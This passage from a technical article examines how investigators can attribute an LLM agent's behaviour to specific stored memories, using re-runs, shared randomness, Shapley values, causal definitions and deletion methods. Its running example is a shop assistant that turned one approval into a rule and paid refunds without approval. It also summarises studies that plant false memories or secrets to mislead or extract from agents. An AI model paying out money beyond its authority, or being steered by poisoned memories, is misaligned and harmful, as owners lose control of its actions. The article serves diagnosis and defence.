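The vote would therefore identify an irrelevant memory as a cause about 16% of the time. If four irrelevant memories are compared with the same three unedited runs, the chance of identifying at least one as a cause is about 37%.

Pan and colleagues give both runs in a pair the same random seed, which can lower these rates. If removing an irrelevant memory left every token probability unchanged, both runs would draw the same tokens and end the same way, so the vote would never identify that memory as the cause. In practice, any deletion shifts the probabilities a little, so the runs may diverge. If their outcomes still have a correlation of 0.5, the 16% falls to about 4%.

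Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general rule:

variance of the difference with separate seeds = variance with a shared seed + 2 × covariance of the outcomes

A shared seed therefore helps when the two runs tend to succeed or fail together, and hurts when one tends to succeed where the other fails. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used shared randomness to compare different models on the same questions, and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples than with independent randomness. Their proofs cover single-token answers, not an agent's whole run. They expect the largest savings when the models are similar. If that also holds for edits to an agent's memory, a shared seed should help most with memories that barely matter, where false alarms are the main danger.

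### Three target quantities

When the investigator averages over many seeds, using the same seeds with and without the memory changes how many runs she needs but not the effect she is estimating. If she instead reuses the random draws from the recorded Friday run, she is asking what would have happened on that occasion rather than what happens on average.

Mahale defines three target quantities, the exact comparisons that a method is meant to estimate. Each is the average outcome after a change to one step, minus the outcome of the recorded run. They differ in what happens after the change:

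- For the *total effect with fresh randomness*, all later steps choose again with new random draws.
- For the *total effect with the original randomness*, later steps choose again but reuse the draws from the recorded run.
- For the *direct effect*, the investigator pins all later actions to the recorded ones, so nothing afterwards can respond to the change.

For instance, Wednesday's note might make the assistant more willing to pay, and might also make it skip a lookup that would have revealed a reason to refuse. Both total effects can include the skipped lookup, but the direct effect excludes it if the lookup would have come after the change.

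### Mahale's four-step chain

To see whether these quantities identify the right step, Mahale worked them out by hand for an artificial chain. It has four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and each takes the value 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips. Steps 0 and 2 have no influence on anything. Step 1 represents a retrieval, and step 3 a tool call that acts on it. Step 3 draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.9, step 3 copies step 1, and otherwise it takes the opposite value. The outcome is

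y = 0.5 × step 1 + 0.5 × step 3

In the recorded run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1, 1. The draw at step 3 was 0.770, so that step copied the retrieval, and the outcome was 1. Mahale then redraws one step at a time.

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws steps 1 and 3. Each then equals 1 with probability 0.5, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Redrawing step 1, the retrieval, has the same effect. When Mahale redraws step 2, the retrieval stays at 1 and step 3 is redrawn too. Step 3 then equals 1 with probability 0.9, so the average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05. Redrawing only step 3 also has an effect of −0.05.

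With the original randomness, redrawing step 0 has exactly zero effect, because the retrieval gets its old draw and comes out as 1 again. Redrawing step 2 also has exactly zero effect. If Mahale redraws the retrieval, it comes out as 1 half the time, and the outcome stays at 1. The other half of the time it comes out as 0, and step 3 copies it because step 3's random number is still 0.770, so the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, and the effect is −0.5.

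The direct effect of the retrieval is measured with step 3 pinned at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 of the retrieval's total effect passes through step 3, and Mahale calls this the mediated effect.

| Quantity | Step 0 (no influence) | Step 1 (retrieval) | Step 2 (no influence) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
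| Total effect, fresh randomness | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total effect, original randomness | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When re-runs use fresh randomness, a step with no influence gets the same score as the decisive step. Mahale proves this happens in every run of the chain, so more re-runs would not help distinguish the two.

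The trouble comes from comparing an average with a single recorded outcome. In this chain, subtracting the next step's effect from each step's effect would separate the steps' effects again, giving 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05. An easier solution for an investigator who deletes a memory is to compare the edited runs with unedited re-runs from the same moment. An irrelevant memory will then have an average effect of zero. Tan and colleagues' influence score doesn't use these re-runs, so if an attack succeeds 70% of the time whatever a memory contains, that memory will still score 0.3 on average.

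Reusing the original randomness has a different weakness. If step 3 had drawn 0.95, it would have done the opposite of the retrieval, and the recorded outcome would have been 0.5. With that same draw, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 changes step 3 from 0 to 1 and leaves the outcome at 0.5. The decisive step therefore has a total effect of exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. This happens in about one run in ten (9.74% of 20,000 draws in Mahale's simulation). The total effect with fresh randomness is also zero on those runs.

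The cancellation is exact only because the outcome weights steps 1 and 3 equally. It did not occur with any of the five other weightings Mahale tried. Still, a zero from one recorded run doesn't show that a step had no influence.

Redrawing also cannot detect the effect of a step where the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation. The redrawn action matches the recorded one, so the measured effect is zero, however much the outcome depends on that step. Mahale therefore advises checking how often the two actions differ.

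The direct effect can depend on events that would rarely happen. With the retrieval changed to 0 and step 3 pinned at 1, the chain is in a combination that it would produce only one time in ten. Similarly, a re-run might force an agent to issue a refund that it would almost never issue after the change.

Dividing a total effect into direct and mediated percentages also doesn't always work, because the two effects can have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also prompt a later check that raises a warning. In a version of the chain with opposing influences, Mahale found a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, which would make the mediated "share" 133%.

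### The point of commitment

Shah had already noticed that an irrelevant early step appears to matter when a re-run uses fresh randomness, because redrawing that step also redraws the important step that follows. To find the last step that could still have prevented a failure, Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, regardless of how large the effects are.

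Mahale applied the rule to 60 recorded runs of the four-step chain, and it selected the tool call every time. With the original randomness, however, the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of the 60 runs. In the other eight, the retrieval's effect probably cancelled to zero.

Mahale does not count the disagreement against Shah, because the methods answer different questions. Shah's rule picks out the tool call, where the outcome became final, while Mahale's measure picks out the retrieval, whose value made most of the difference. In the shop, Shah's rule would help the owner decide where to require an approval, and Mahale's measure would be more useful for finding out why the assistant chose to pay.

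Mahale's tests, like Shah's, use only artificial chains with built-in causes. They show that the calculations are right for such chains, but not how often an exact zero or a disagreement would occur with a deployed agent, which has many more steps and possible actions.

### Sharing randomness when the texts differ

Two runs given the same seed soon fall out of alignment. An ordinary random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each draw takes the next number. If the edited assistant writes one extra word, all its later draws use different numbers from those in the original run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of interacting people and proposes tying each random number to an event, such as a contact between two particular people at a particular time. Sakib does the same for tool failures, and Mahale ties each number to the run, the step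 and the repetition.

Even with the same random number, the two runs may choose different tokens, because the edit changed the probabilities. The total variation distance measures this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no token is possible in both runs. If the distance is d, no method of sampling from these probabilities can make the two runs choose the same token with a probability above 1 − d.

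The simplest way to pick a token with a random number is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and take the token on which the number falls. A small change in an early token's probability shifts all the tokens after it, so agreement between runs that use the same random numbers can drop sharply when the vocabulary is large.

*Maximal coupling* reaches the limit of 1 − d. It keeps the original token if the edit made that token no less probable. If the edit made the token less probable, maximal coupling keeps it with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one, and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that gained probability. This requires both sets of probabilities at each step, which according to Mahale means one extra run of the model per step unless someone saved the original probabilities.

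Gumbel sampling needs less information. The software adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with its correct probability. If the edited run uses the same random numbers, the software picks the original token again unless the edit has raised another token's probability enough, relative to the original's, to give it a higher total. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) proved in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that the two choices agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), and found in experiments that agreement often comes close to the limit.

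Mahale compared the line method with maximal coupling at a distance of 0.18, using vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. The figure for Gumbel sampling follows from Daliri and colleagues' formula.

| Method | What the edited run needs | Chance of the same token at a distance of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on a line | The original random number | 0.4% to 63%, depending on the vocabulary and the probabilities |
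| Gumbel sampling | The original random number for each token | At least 69% |
| Maximal coupling | The original token and both sets of probabilities | 82% |

Mahale's figures come from made-up probabilities, not from a language model. Even with the best method, long texts usually diverge. If two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, a 200-token reply has only about a 13% chance of being identical in both. Once the texts differ, the random number for the 50th token may apply to a refund amount in one run and to a greeting in the other.

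If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can still reconstruct possible ones. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from a finished text and draw Gumbel numbers that would have led the model to write exactly that text. They then change the model and generate again with the same numbers. With GPT2-XL and a Llama model, they found that edits aimed at one trait, such as gender, also changed unrelated text. The method could also be used with a changed history instead of a changed model.

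The reconstructed numbers may differ from the ones the software used. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that two sampling methods can give the same probabilities in every experiment but imply different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Without a record of the sampling method and its random numbers, the investigator's answer about Friday's refund would depend partly on an assumption that re-runs can't test. She doesn't need that assumption to estimate how often the note leads to unapproved refunds, because she only has to compare the rates with and without the note.

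## How is responsibility divided when several memories act together?

On Friday the shop's assistant read two memories that could have encouraged the refund: Wednesday's note and the record of the €140 helmet. Suppose the investigator re-runs it with both memories, with each one alone and with neither, often enough to be sure of the rates. Depending on how the memories work together, she might get either of these sets of results:

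| What the assistant reads | Refund rate if the memories are redundant | Refund rate if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the note | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only the helmet record | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The leave-one-out effect of a memory is the change in the outcome when only that memory is removed. Suppose a note and a record together raise the rate of a behaviour from 0.1 to 0.9. If they are redundant, deleting either one leaves the rate at 0.9, so each has an effect of 0. If both are needed, deleting either one lowers the rate to 0.1, so each has an effect of 0.8. These effects add up to 1.6, twice the combined effect of the two memories.

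In all these re-runs she edits the memory store as it stood on Friday, without replaying the days before it. Removing Monday's conversation therefore doesn't remove the note, even if that conversation led the assistant to write it.

### Shapley values and interaction terms

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To calculate it for memories, the investigator starts with none, adds them one at a time and notes how much each addition changes the rate. A memory's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the rate over all possible orders of adding the memories.

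Two memories can be added in two orders, and a memory's Shapley value is its average effect over both. If the memories are redundant, the note raises the rate by 0.8 when she adds it first and by 0 when she adds it second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. If both are needed, the note adds 0 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, which also averages 0.4. The record's value is 0.4 in each case too, and the two values add up to the total effect of 0.8, as Shapley values always do.

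This avoids assigning no responsibility to either memory or counting the same effect twice. However, it gives the same result whether either memory alone can cause the refunds or both are needed. To stop the refunds, the owner has to delete both memories in the first case but only one in the second.

An interaction term tells the situations apart. *Retrieval as Traversal* (2026) defines one for a pair of memories, which in the shop would be

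interaction = rate with both − rate with only the note − rate with only the record + rate with neither

The interaction term is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 for redundant memories and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 for memories that work only together. The signs depend on what the investigator scores, and would reverse if she counted the runs in which the assistant asked for approval. She needs no extra runs to calculate the term, because the Shapley values already use all four rates, but it is noisier than a leave-one-out effect because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two.

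Redundancy also makes each Shapley value smaller as the number of copies grows. In *MeClear*, a method for clearing harmful memories from an agent's context, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that if any one of *r* memories is enough to cause the harm, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/*r* of the total. Suppose the assistant had written 16 versions of its note, any one of which would raise the refund rate by 0.8. Each would have a Shapley value of 0.05. The method acts only on harms larger than 0.05, so it would miss all 16, though in the paper's tests the agent retrieved only five memories at a time.

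### Estimating the values from re-runs

Ten memories can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so investigators draw a random sample of orders. Shah does this for the steps of an agent's run. To add a step, Shah keeps its recorded action, and the agent chooses again at the steps not yet added. Shah also uses each sampled order in reverse, so a step added early in one order is added late in the other.

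To check the method, Shah built an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third, adding up to 0.909 against a true total of 0.91. How the total is split among the steps is a harder test than the sum, because the changes along any order add up to the total however they are divided. On the same process, the effects of single steps added up to more than the total.

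Different orders often pass through the same subset, so the investigator could measure each subset once and save the result. Shah avoids this because it gives false confidence. In the shop, every order paired with its reverse uses the same four rates. If the investigator saved those rates, each pair would give exactly the same Shapley value, and a confidence interval based on the spread between pairs would have zero width, even though the value's standard error would be about 0.07 with 20 runs behind each rate. She can still reuse the runs if she calculates the uncertainty from the outcomes of individual runs.

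Yang and colleagues save their results and acknowledge that their error bound covers only the sampling of orders, not errors in the measured rates. In one of their examples, two paraphrases of the same false date did equal damage when tested one at a time but received estimated values of −0.094 and −0.219.

Even so, Shapley estimates found many harmful memories that leave-one-out tests missed. Yang and colleagues gave a Kimi model questions about long conversations and planted false memories among the ones it retrieved. With one false memory, leave-one-out tests led to a correct answer in 87.2% of cases, and Shapley estimates from 16 sampled orders did so in 89.6%. With two redundant false memories, the figures were 6.3% and 68.4%. When it took both false memories to mislead the model, Shapley estimates led to a correct answer in 91.8% of cases. The paper's overall results imply about the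 same rate for leave-one-out tests, as expected if removing either memory is enough.

Removing several memories at once may matter more than using the Shapley formula. ContextCite, which removes random groups of memories and fits a simple additive model to the results, restored the correct answer in 81.5% of all cases, compared with 82.3% for the Shapley method. The results also do not show how common redundancy is in real memory stores, because Yang and colleagues constructed the cases themselves and kept only the 15% of their proposed cases that behaved as intended.

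### What counts as a cause when another would have done the same?

Redundant causes are an old problem in philosophy and law. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repeat an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which two fires approach a house, and the first burns it down before the second arrives. Most people would call the first fire the cause, although the second would have burned the house down anyway.

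It fails the "but-for" test, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes as the standard one in law: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. A leave-one-out effect is the same test applied to rates. If the shop's two memories are redundant, neither passes. (The definitions that follow concern events that either happen or don't, so it helps to read the rate of 0.9 as "always" and 0.1 as "never".)

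In the 1960s the philosopher John Mackie described a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for a result. The part need not be sufficient by itself, and another set could have had the same result. The note, the customer's request and the assistant's access to the refund tool are together enough for Friday's refund. Without the note, the other two are not enough, so the note is a cause. The helmet record is a cause by the same reasoning. Under Wright's similar test for legal cases, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient.

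Halpern and Pearl instead test whether a fact is a cause while setting other facts to chosen values, including values those facts did not have. To test the helmet record, the investigator may suppose that the note was absent. The refund then depends on the record, so the record is a cause, and the same argument shows that the note is one too. To limit this freedom, the definition also requires that the refund still happens if the record stays and she makes any of the supposed changes. Halpern and Pearl apply the definition to two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Each match is a cause whether one match is enough to burn down the forest or both are needed, so the definition, like the Shapley value, gives the same answer in both situations.

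Halpern's 2015 revision distinguishes the case where either memory is enough from the case where both are needed. It lets the investigator hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. If either memory is enough, she has to leave the note in place because it was present on Friday, and removing the record then makes no difference. The two memories together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If both memories are needed, each is a cause by itself. In this example, a cause in Halpern's sense is also the smallest set of memories that the owner would have to delete to change the behaviour. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers compares twelve formal definitions and finds that one is equivalent to this revision.

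The revision also handles a case that the refund rates cannot distinguish from ordinary redundancy. Suppose the assistant found the helmet record on Friday, paid the refund and never retrieved the note, but would have searched again and found the note if the record had been missing. Deleting memories from the store would give the same four rates as ordinary redundancy, and therefore the same Shapley values and interaction term, even though the note had no part in Friday's refund. Under Halpern's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the assistant did not retrieve the note. Removing the record then prevents the refund, so the record is a cause and the note is not. In a re-run, she would cut the record from the logged context and block any new search.

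This verdict depends on including retrieval in the analysis. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective because they depend on such choices. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the situation is better. A log of what the agent retrieved can settle part of that argument.

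### Searching through many memories

A set of *n* memories has 2ⁿ subsets. Ten memories have 1,024 subsets, so testing each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Twenty memories have more than a million subsets. With only five components of an agent's software to study, *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) could test all 32 combinations. It found 183 violations of submodularity, the rule that a component adds less when more components are already present. When this rule fails, picking components one at a time is unreliable, because a component that seems useless at first may become valuable once another is in place.

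Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls testing every subset of memories infeasible and instead compares using each memory alone with using none. This would detect the shop's two memories if they were redundant, because either one alone would raise the refund rate, but not if the rate rose only when both were present. Srivastava's method scored best overall on 87 questions about long conversations, but those questions had only 89 useful memories in total, so the test could show very little about answers that need two.

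An investigator can test each memory alone and also remove each one in turn from the full set. A memory that has an effect alone but makes no difference when removed probably has a substitute among the others. One that makes a difference only when removed probably works in combination with another memory. With the full and empty sets included, this takes 2*n* + 2 subsets, or 22 for ten memories. The tests can still miss memories that matter. For instance, if memories A and B together cause the refund and so do C and D, neither test detects any of the four, because none has an effect alone and removing any one leaves the other pair intact.

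Bisection is faster still when a single memory is responsible. The investigator deletes half the memories, checks whether the behaviour stops, and repeats the test on the half that seems to contain the responsible memory. Six rounds are enough for 64 memories. Randomness in the agent's behaviour makes each round less reliable, and if each has a 5% chance of error, all six are correct only 74% of the time.

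This search fails when redundant memories are in different halves, because the behaviour continues whichever half she deletes. She can instead delete everything and restore one half at a time until she finds a memory that brings the behaviour back. She then leaves that memory out and repeats the search until nothing brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs two memories together and they are in different halves, restoring either half alone won't bring it back, so she has to keep one half in place while she searches the other.

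Old logs are a poor substitute for these tests. Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its log cannot determine the Shapley value of any of them, however long the log is. Suppose the shop's assistant always reads two memories and pays 90% of the time. It might pay 10% of the time without memories, with each memory adding 40 percentage points, or it might pay 90% of the time anyway, with the memories adding nothing. The log fits both explanations. Behnam proposes varying how many memories the agent retrieves, which re-runs can do without affecting customers.

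Several recent methods look for interactions without testing every subset. They assume that only a few interactions matter, in which case a limited sample of subsets can reveal them. *SPEX* (2025) searched a text of 128 sentences, and the most important three-sentence interaction it found consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls to find interactions of up to five items among 100.

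Butler and colleagues reduced the number of calls about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the sampled results. Their method relies on a pattern they observed in language models: when several items have an important interaction, smaller groups of those items usually have important effects too. The trees do worse when that pattern is missing. For example, two notes might each prompt a refund alone but contradict each other, so that the assistant stops to ask when it reads both. Each note's effect is then zero when averaged over the other's presence and absence, so the trees have little basis for choosing a first split. The Shapley value of each note is also 0.

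The fitted trees can approximate the model inaccurately. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) estimate this error from the sampled subsets, correct for it, and report lower errors than ProxySPEX. The correction becomes noisy with many items or large interactions, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 items. That would cover the few memories an agent usually retrieves, but not its whole memory store.

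Each sample also takes more computation with an agent. When ProxySPEX was tested on language models, a single calculation gave the value of a subset, such as the probability the model assigned to its original answer. An investigator who needs 20 runs of an agent to estimate each refund rate would need 40,000 runs for 2,000 subsets.

### Is a Shapley value a causal effect?

The 0.4 in the shop example comes from a rule for sharing, and no single deletion changes the refund rate by that amount. Deleting the note changes it by 0 if the memories are redundant and by 0.8 if both are needed. As Behnam explains, the Shapley value takes whatever a group of memories contributes jointly and divides it equally among the members. It is the only division that satisfies four conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable members get equal shares. These conditions are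 reasonable for dividing money fairly, but a causal effect need not have shares at all.

The Banzhaf value is another rule for dividing responsibility, and it gives different numbers from the same re-runs. It averages a memory's effect over all subsets of the other memories, weighting each subset equally. If any one of three memories is enough to raise the refund rate by 0.8, each has a Shapley value of 0.27 but a Banzhaf value of 0.2, and the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.6. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies memory in agents that manage investments, prefers a measure close to the Banzhaf value. It estimates the effects of four factors from eight of their 16 combinations, and notes that equal weighting is the most robust to noisy outcomes. This is a statistical reason for choosing a rule, but it doesn't make either set of shares more correct.

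Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that every term in its average is a causal effect. Each term is the change in the refund rate when the investigator adds the memory to a given set of others, and she can measure it by re-running the agent. The Shapley value is the expected effect of adding the memory to a randomly chosen set, which is sensible to use when nobody knows what else the agent will retrieve. *MemLens* (2026), for example, uses Shapley values to find low-value fragments that a memory store can replace with one better memory.

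The reply justifies the average, but it doesn't justify saying that a memory is responsible for 0.4 of Friday's refund, because the background on Friday was not random. Yang and colleagues in effect accept this limit. Their software uses Shapley values only to select and rank the memories that may have caused the error. It then deletes the highest-ranked memory, then the top two, and so on, re-running the agent after each deletion to see whether the answer is now correct.

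## If a conversation is removed, what happens to everything that followed it?

Editing the shop assistant's memory as it stood on Friday shows how reading a stored note affects the assistant. The owner might instead ask whether the assistant would have paid the €120 if Monday's conversation about the helmet had never happened. By Friday, that conversation had left a record, contributed to Wednesday's note and perhaps changed what customers wrote later in the week. The investigator must decide which of these to remove along with the conversation, and different choices can give very different answers.

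### Three ways to remove a conversation

| Removal | What the investigator does | What is left of Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it at retrieval | Stops Friday's search from returning the helmet record | The record itself, Wednesday's note and anything later built on them |
| Delete the record | Deletes the conversation and the helmet record from the store | Wednesday's note and anything later built on it |
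| Go back and regenerate | Restores the assistant to Monday morning, skips the conversation and has the assistant write all later notes again | Only its effect on later conversations, if she reuses the recorded ones |

Hiding a record and deleting it have the same effect if the assistant acts once on Friday and then stops. The effects can differ if it continues, because software that writes new notes may read the hidden record directly from the store. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one system that keeps every old version of a memory and omits outdated ones from normal searches, but returns them on request.

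The third method comes closest to the owner's question. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which tests what agents retain after deletions, uses a similar standard. It compares two agents, one that saw a piece of information before it was deleted and one that never saw it.

The investigator should also regenerate the notes with Monday's conversation left in, because a model that summarises the same week twice will probably write two different sets of notes. If the software summarises four conversations at a time, leaving one out also changes how the rest of the week's conversations are grouped. Replacing Monday's conversation with a harmless one avoids this.

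### What deletion leaves behind

Memory software often builds new memories from old ones. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), programs such as mem0 retrieve related memories and pass them, along with the latest messages, to a model, which then writes new ones. In one test the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Deleting a message leaves these derived memories in place. One version of mem0 also copied the text of deleted memories into a history table, but the copy affects a re-run only if the agent can read it.

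In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much information survives deletion. They planted secrets in chat histories. Each secret was a random code introduced as "my private session token". The agent stored both the messages and a summary of their key facts. The researchers then deleted the secret in several ways and tried to get the agent to reveal it.

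With a Gemma model, the agent revealed 21% of the secrets from its summaries, both when nothing had been deleted and after the researchers removed the secrets from the original messages. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 22%. The deletion therefore had no detectable effect on how many secrets the agent revealed. The rates were only about 20% because most summaries had left the secret out. The agent revealed none when the researchers rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, deleted the secrets from the summaries or replaced them with a redaction mark.

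The deletion test used only 50 chat histories and counted only exact copies of the random code, which is easy to find and remove. It would not have detected a trace like the shop's note that "the owner prefers quick refunds", which shares almost no words with the conversation that led to it.

### Finding the notes that came from a conversation

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include every later message derived from the deleted content. This requires the software to keep provenance, a record of what each item came from. Without that record, the investigator has to look for the derived messages herself.

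Searching for similar text misses some of the later material that depends on a removed conversation. *MemCut* (2026) tested which facts an agent could still recover after a deletion and cleanup. In 12 of 16 configurations, facts that depend on a chain of relationships survived more often than any other kind. The evidence for such facts names the right people and companies but does not use the words of the deletion request, which may be why a similarity search overlooks it.

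Following the notes' citations is not reliable either. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written about long conversations, each citing its source passages. The cited passages did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In about 60% of these cases, earlier passages that the model had not cited supplied the missing support. An investigator who deleted only the notes that cite Monday's conversation could therefore miss others that depend on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that software that condenses its memories into summaries may already have destroyed the links needed for a full deletion.

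If she does find every derived note and deletes them all, she may also lose something useful that Wednesday's note kept from Tuesday. When Liu and Zhao withheld a correct memory from three models, failures on questions that needed it rose by 93 to 99.5 percentage points. A change in the assistant's behaviour after such a deletion might come from losing Tuesday's information.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing the derived memories and then restoring repaired versions. A repaired memory returns only after it passes a check and the memories it depends on have returned. Databases do something similar when they recalculate stored results after the underlying data change. Like regeneration, the method keeps what the remaining sources support. It also requires a complete record of which memories came from which.

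### How notes drift and reproduce

A note can become less faithful to its source each time a model rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and counted two kinds of error: timing errors, which change when something happened, and certainty errors, which turn a plan or a possibility into a fact. In one example, a woman hoped to establish a sports academy, but the agent's rewritten memory described her as actively building one.

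| Model that wrote the memories | Timing errors at first | Timing errors by round 4 | Certainty errors at first | Certainty errors by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive, because the set of memories, the writing settings and the number of citations also changed between rounds. Rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

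Drift makes blame harder to assign. If the investigator removes Monday's conversation and regenerates the notes, the whole effect of Wednesday's note counts as an effect of the conversation, even though the assistant turned a single approval into a rule. She can separate the two causes by running a third version that keeps the conversation but corrects the note. If the unapproved refunds stop in that version too, the conversation caused them only through the assistant's mistake.

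Earlier notes also influence later ones on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues, whose puzzle experiments came up earlier, gave models the same examples of household tasks either all at once or in batches. The notes written in batches led to success rates 17 to 38 points lower. In a separate test with puzzles, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Puzzles solved |
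|---|---|
| It could rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| It could only add notes, and saw the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| It could only add notes, and did not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| It kept the original examples and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

In this comparison, hiding the earlier notes made a difference of 20 points, against 6.8 for the rewriting of existing notes, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most damaging step. If the shop's assistant works similarly, Monday's conversation could affect a note about Thursday's customers simply because the assistant could see Wednesday's note when it wrote the new one. The investigator therefore has to regenerate every note written after Monday, including those that seem unrelated to refunds.

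A note can even return after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. A mistaken note leads the agent to act wrongly, the software records the action, and the agent later draws the same mistaken lesson from the record. In the shop, Wednesday's note might lead to a quick refund on Thursday. If the owner then deleted the note, the assistant could read Thursday's record and conclude again that quick refunds are the rule.

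Wang and colleagues show formally that deleting only the original note leaves unchanged every note derived from it and every record of actions taken under its influence. This follows from the definition of the deletion, not from an experiment. The result doesn't mean that the agent will retrieve what is left.

Their experiments support the cycle only indirectly. In one, the agent wrote guidance for each task and either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it raised success by 3.3 to 28 points across all four comparisons, which shows that storing the guidance did harm, but not that errors passed from one note to the next. The researchers also flagged notes that the agent tended to retrieve in tasks it failed. In most of the six settings, notes with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often, by as much as 55 points. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any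 error being passed on, and the paper gives no group sizes for this comparison.

### When the later conversations would have been different

Regenerating the notes from the recorded conversations assumes that those conversations would have happened anyway. Suppose that Monday's customer tells a friend about the easy refund, and that on Tuesday the friend asks for one too. The friend writes with probability 0.9 if Monday's conversation took place and 0.2 if it did not. The rate of unapproved refunds on Friday depends on both conversations:

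| | No Tuesday conversation | Tuesday conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No Monday conversation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Monday conversation | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Both conversations are in the log. If the investigator removes Monday's and keeps Tuesday's, the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, an effect of 0.3.

She can also let Tuesday's outcome vary. With Monday's conversation, the average rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Without it, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The effect is 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57, almost twice as large.

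Tuesday has to vary in both groups of runs. If she compared the recorded history, in which the friend did write, with runs where Tuesday varies, she would get 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62. The extra 0.05 comes from the chance that the friend would not have written even after Monday's conversation.

The effect of 0.30 is the better guide to what removing Monday from the assistant's memory would achieve now, because Tuesday has already happened. If the owner is deciding whether to make such exceptions in future, 0.57 is more useful because it includes the effect of the customers an exception attracts.

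### Rege's two quantities

Rege gives a general account of this problem for systems that learn from data they help to create. The learner has a state that changes after each interaction and affects what happens next. The state can be a model's weights, but the definition is broad enough to cover a memory store.

Each interaction has a weight. The learner learns from it normally at a weight of 1 and not at all at 0. Rege changes the weight of one interaction from 1 to 1 + ε and measures how fast the final outcome changes as ε moves away from 0. For a note that is either in the store or not, only ε = −1 makes sense, which sets the weight to 0. Even that removes less than the investigator did above, because Monday's conversation still takes place and the customer still gets the money, but the assistant doesn't learn from it.

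Rege compares fixed-log replay with *conditional intervention*, in which history stays fixed up to and including the chosen interaction and the altered learner then collects new data. The two are related as follows:

effect under intervention = average effect under fixed-log replay + future-data term

The future-data term multiplies the change in each possible continuation's probability by the outcome that follows, and adds up the results. It is zero if each continuation is as likely for the altered learner as for the original, or if every continuation leads to the same outcome.

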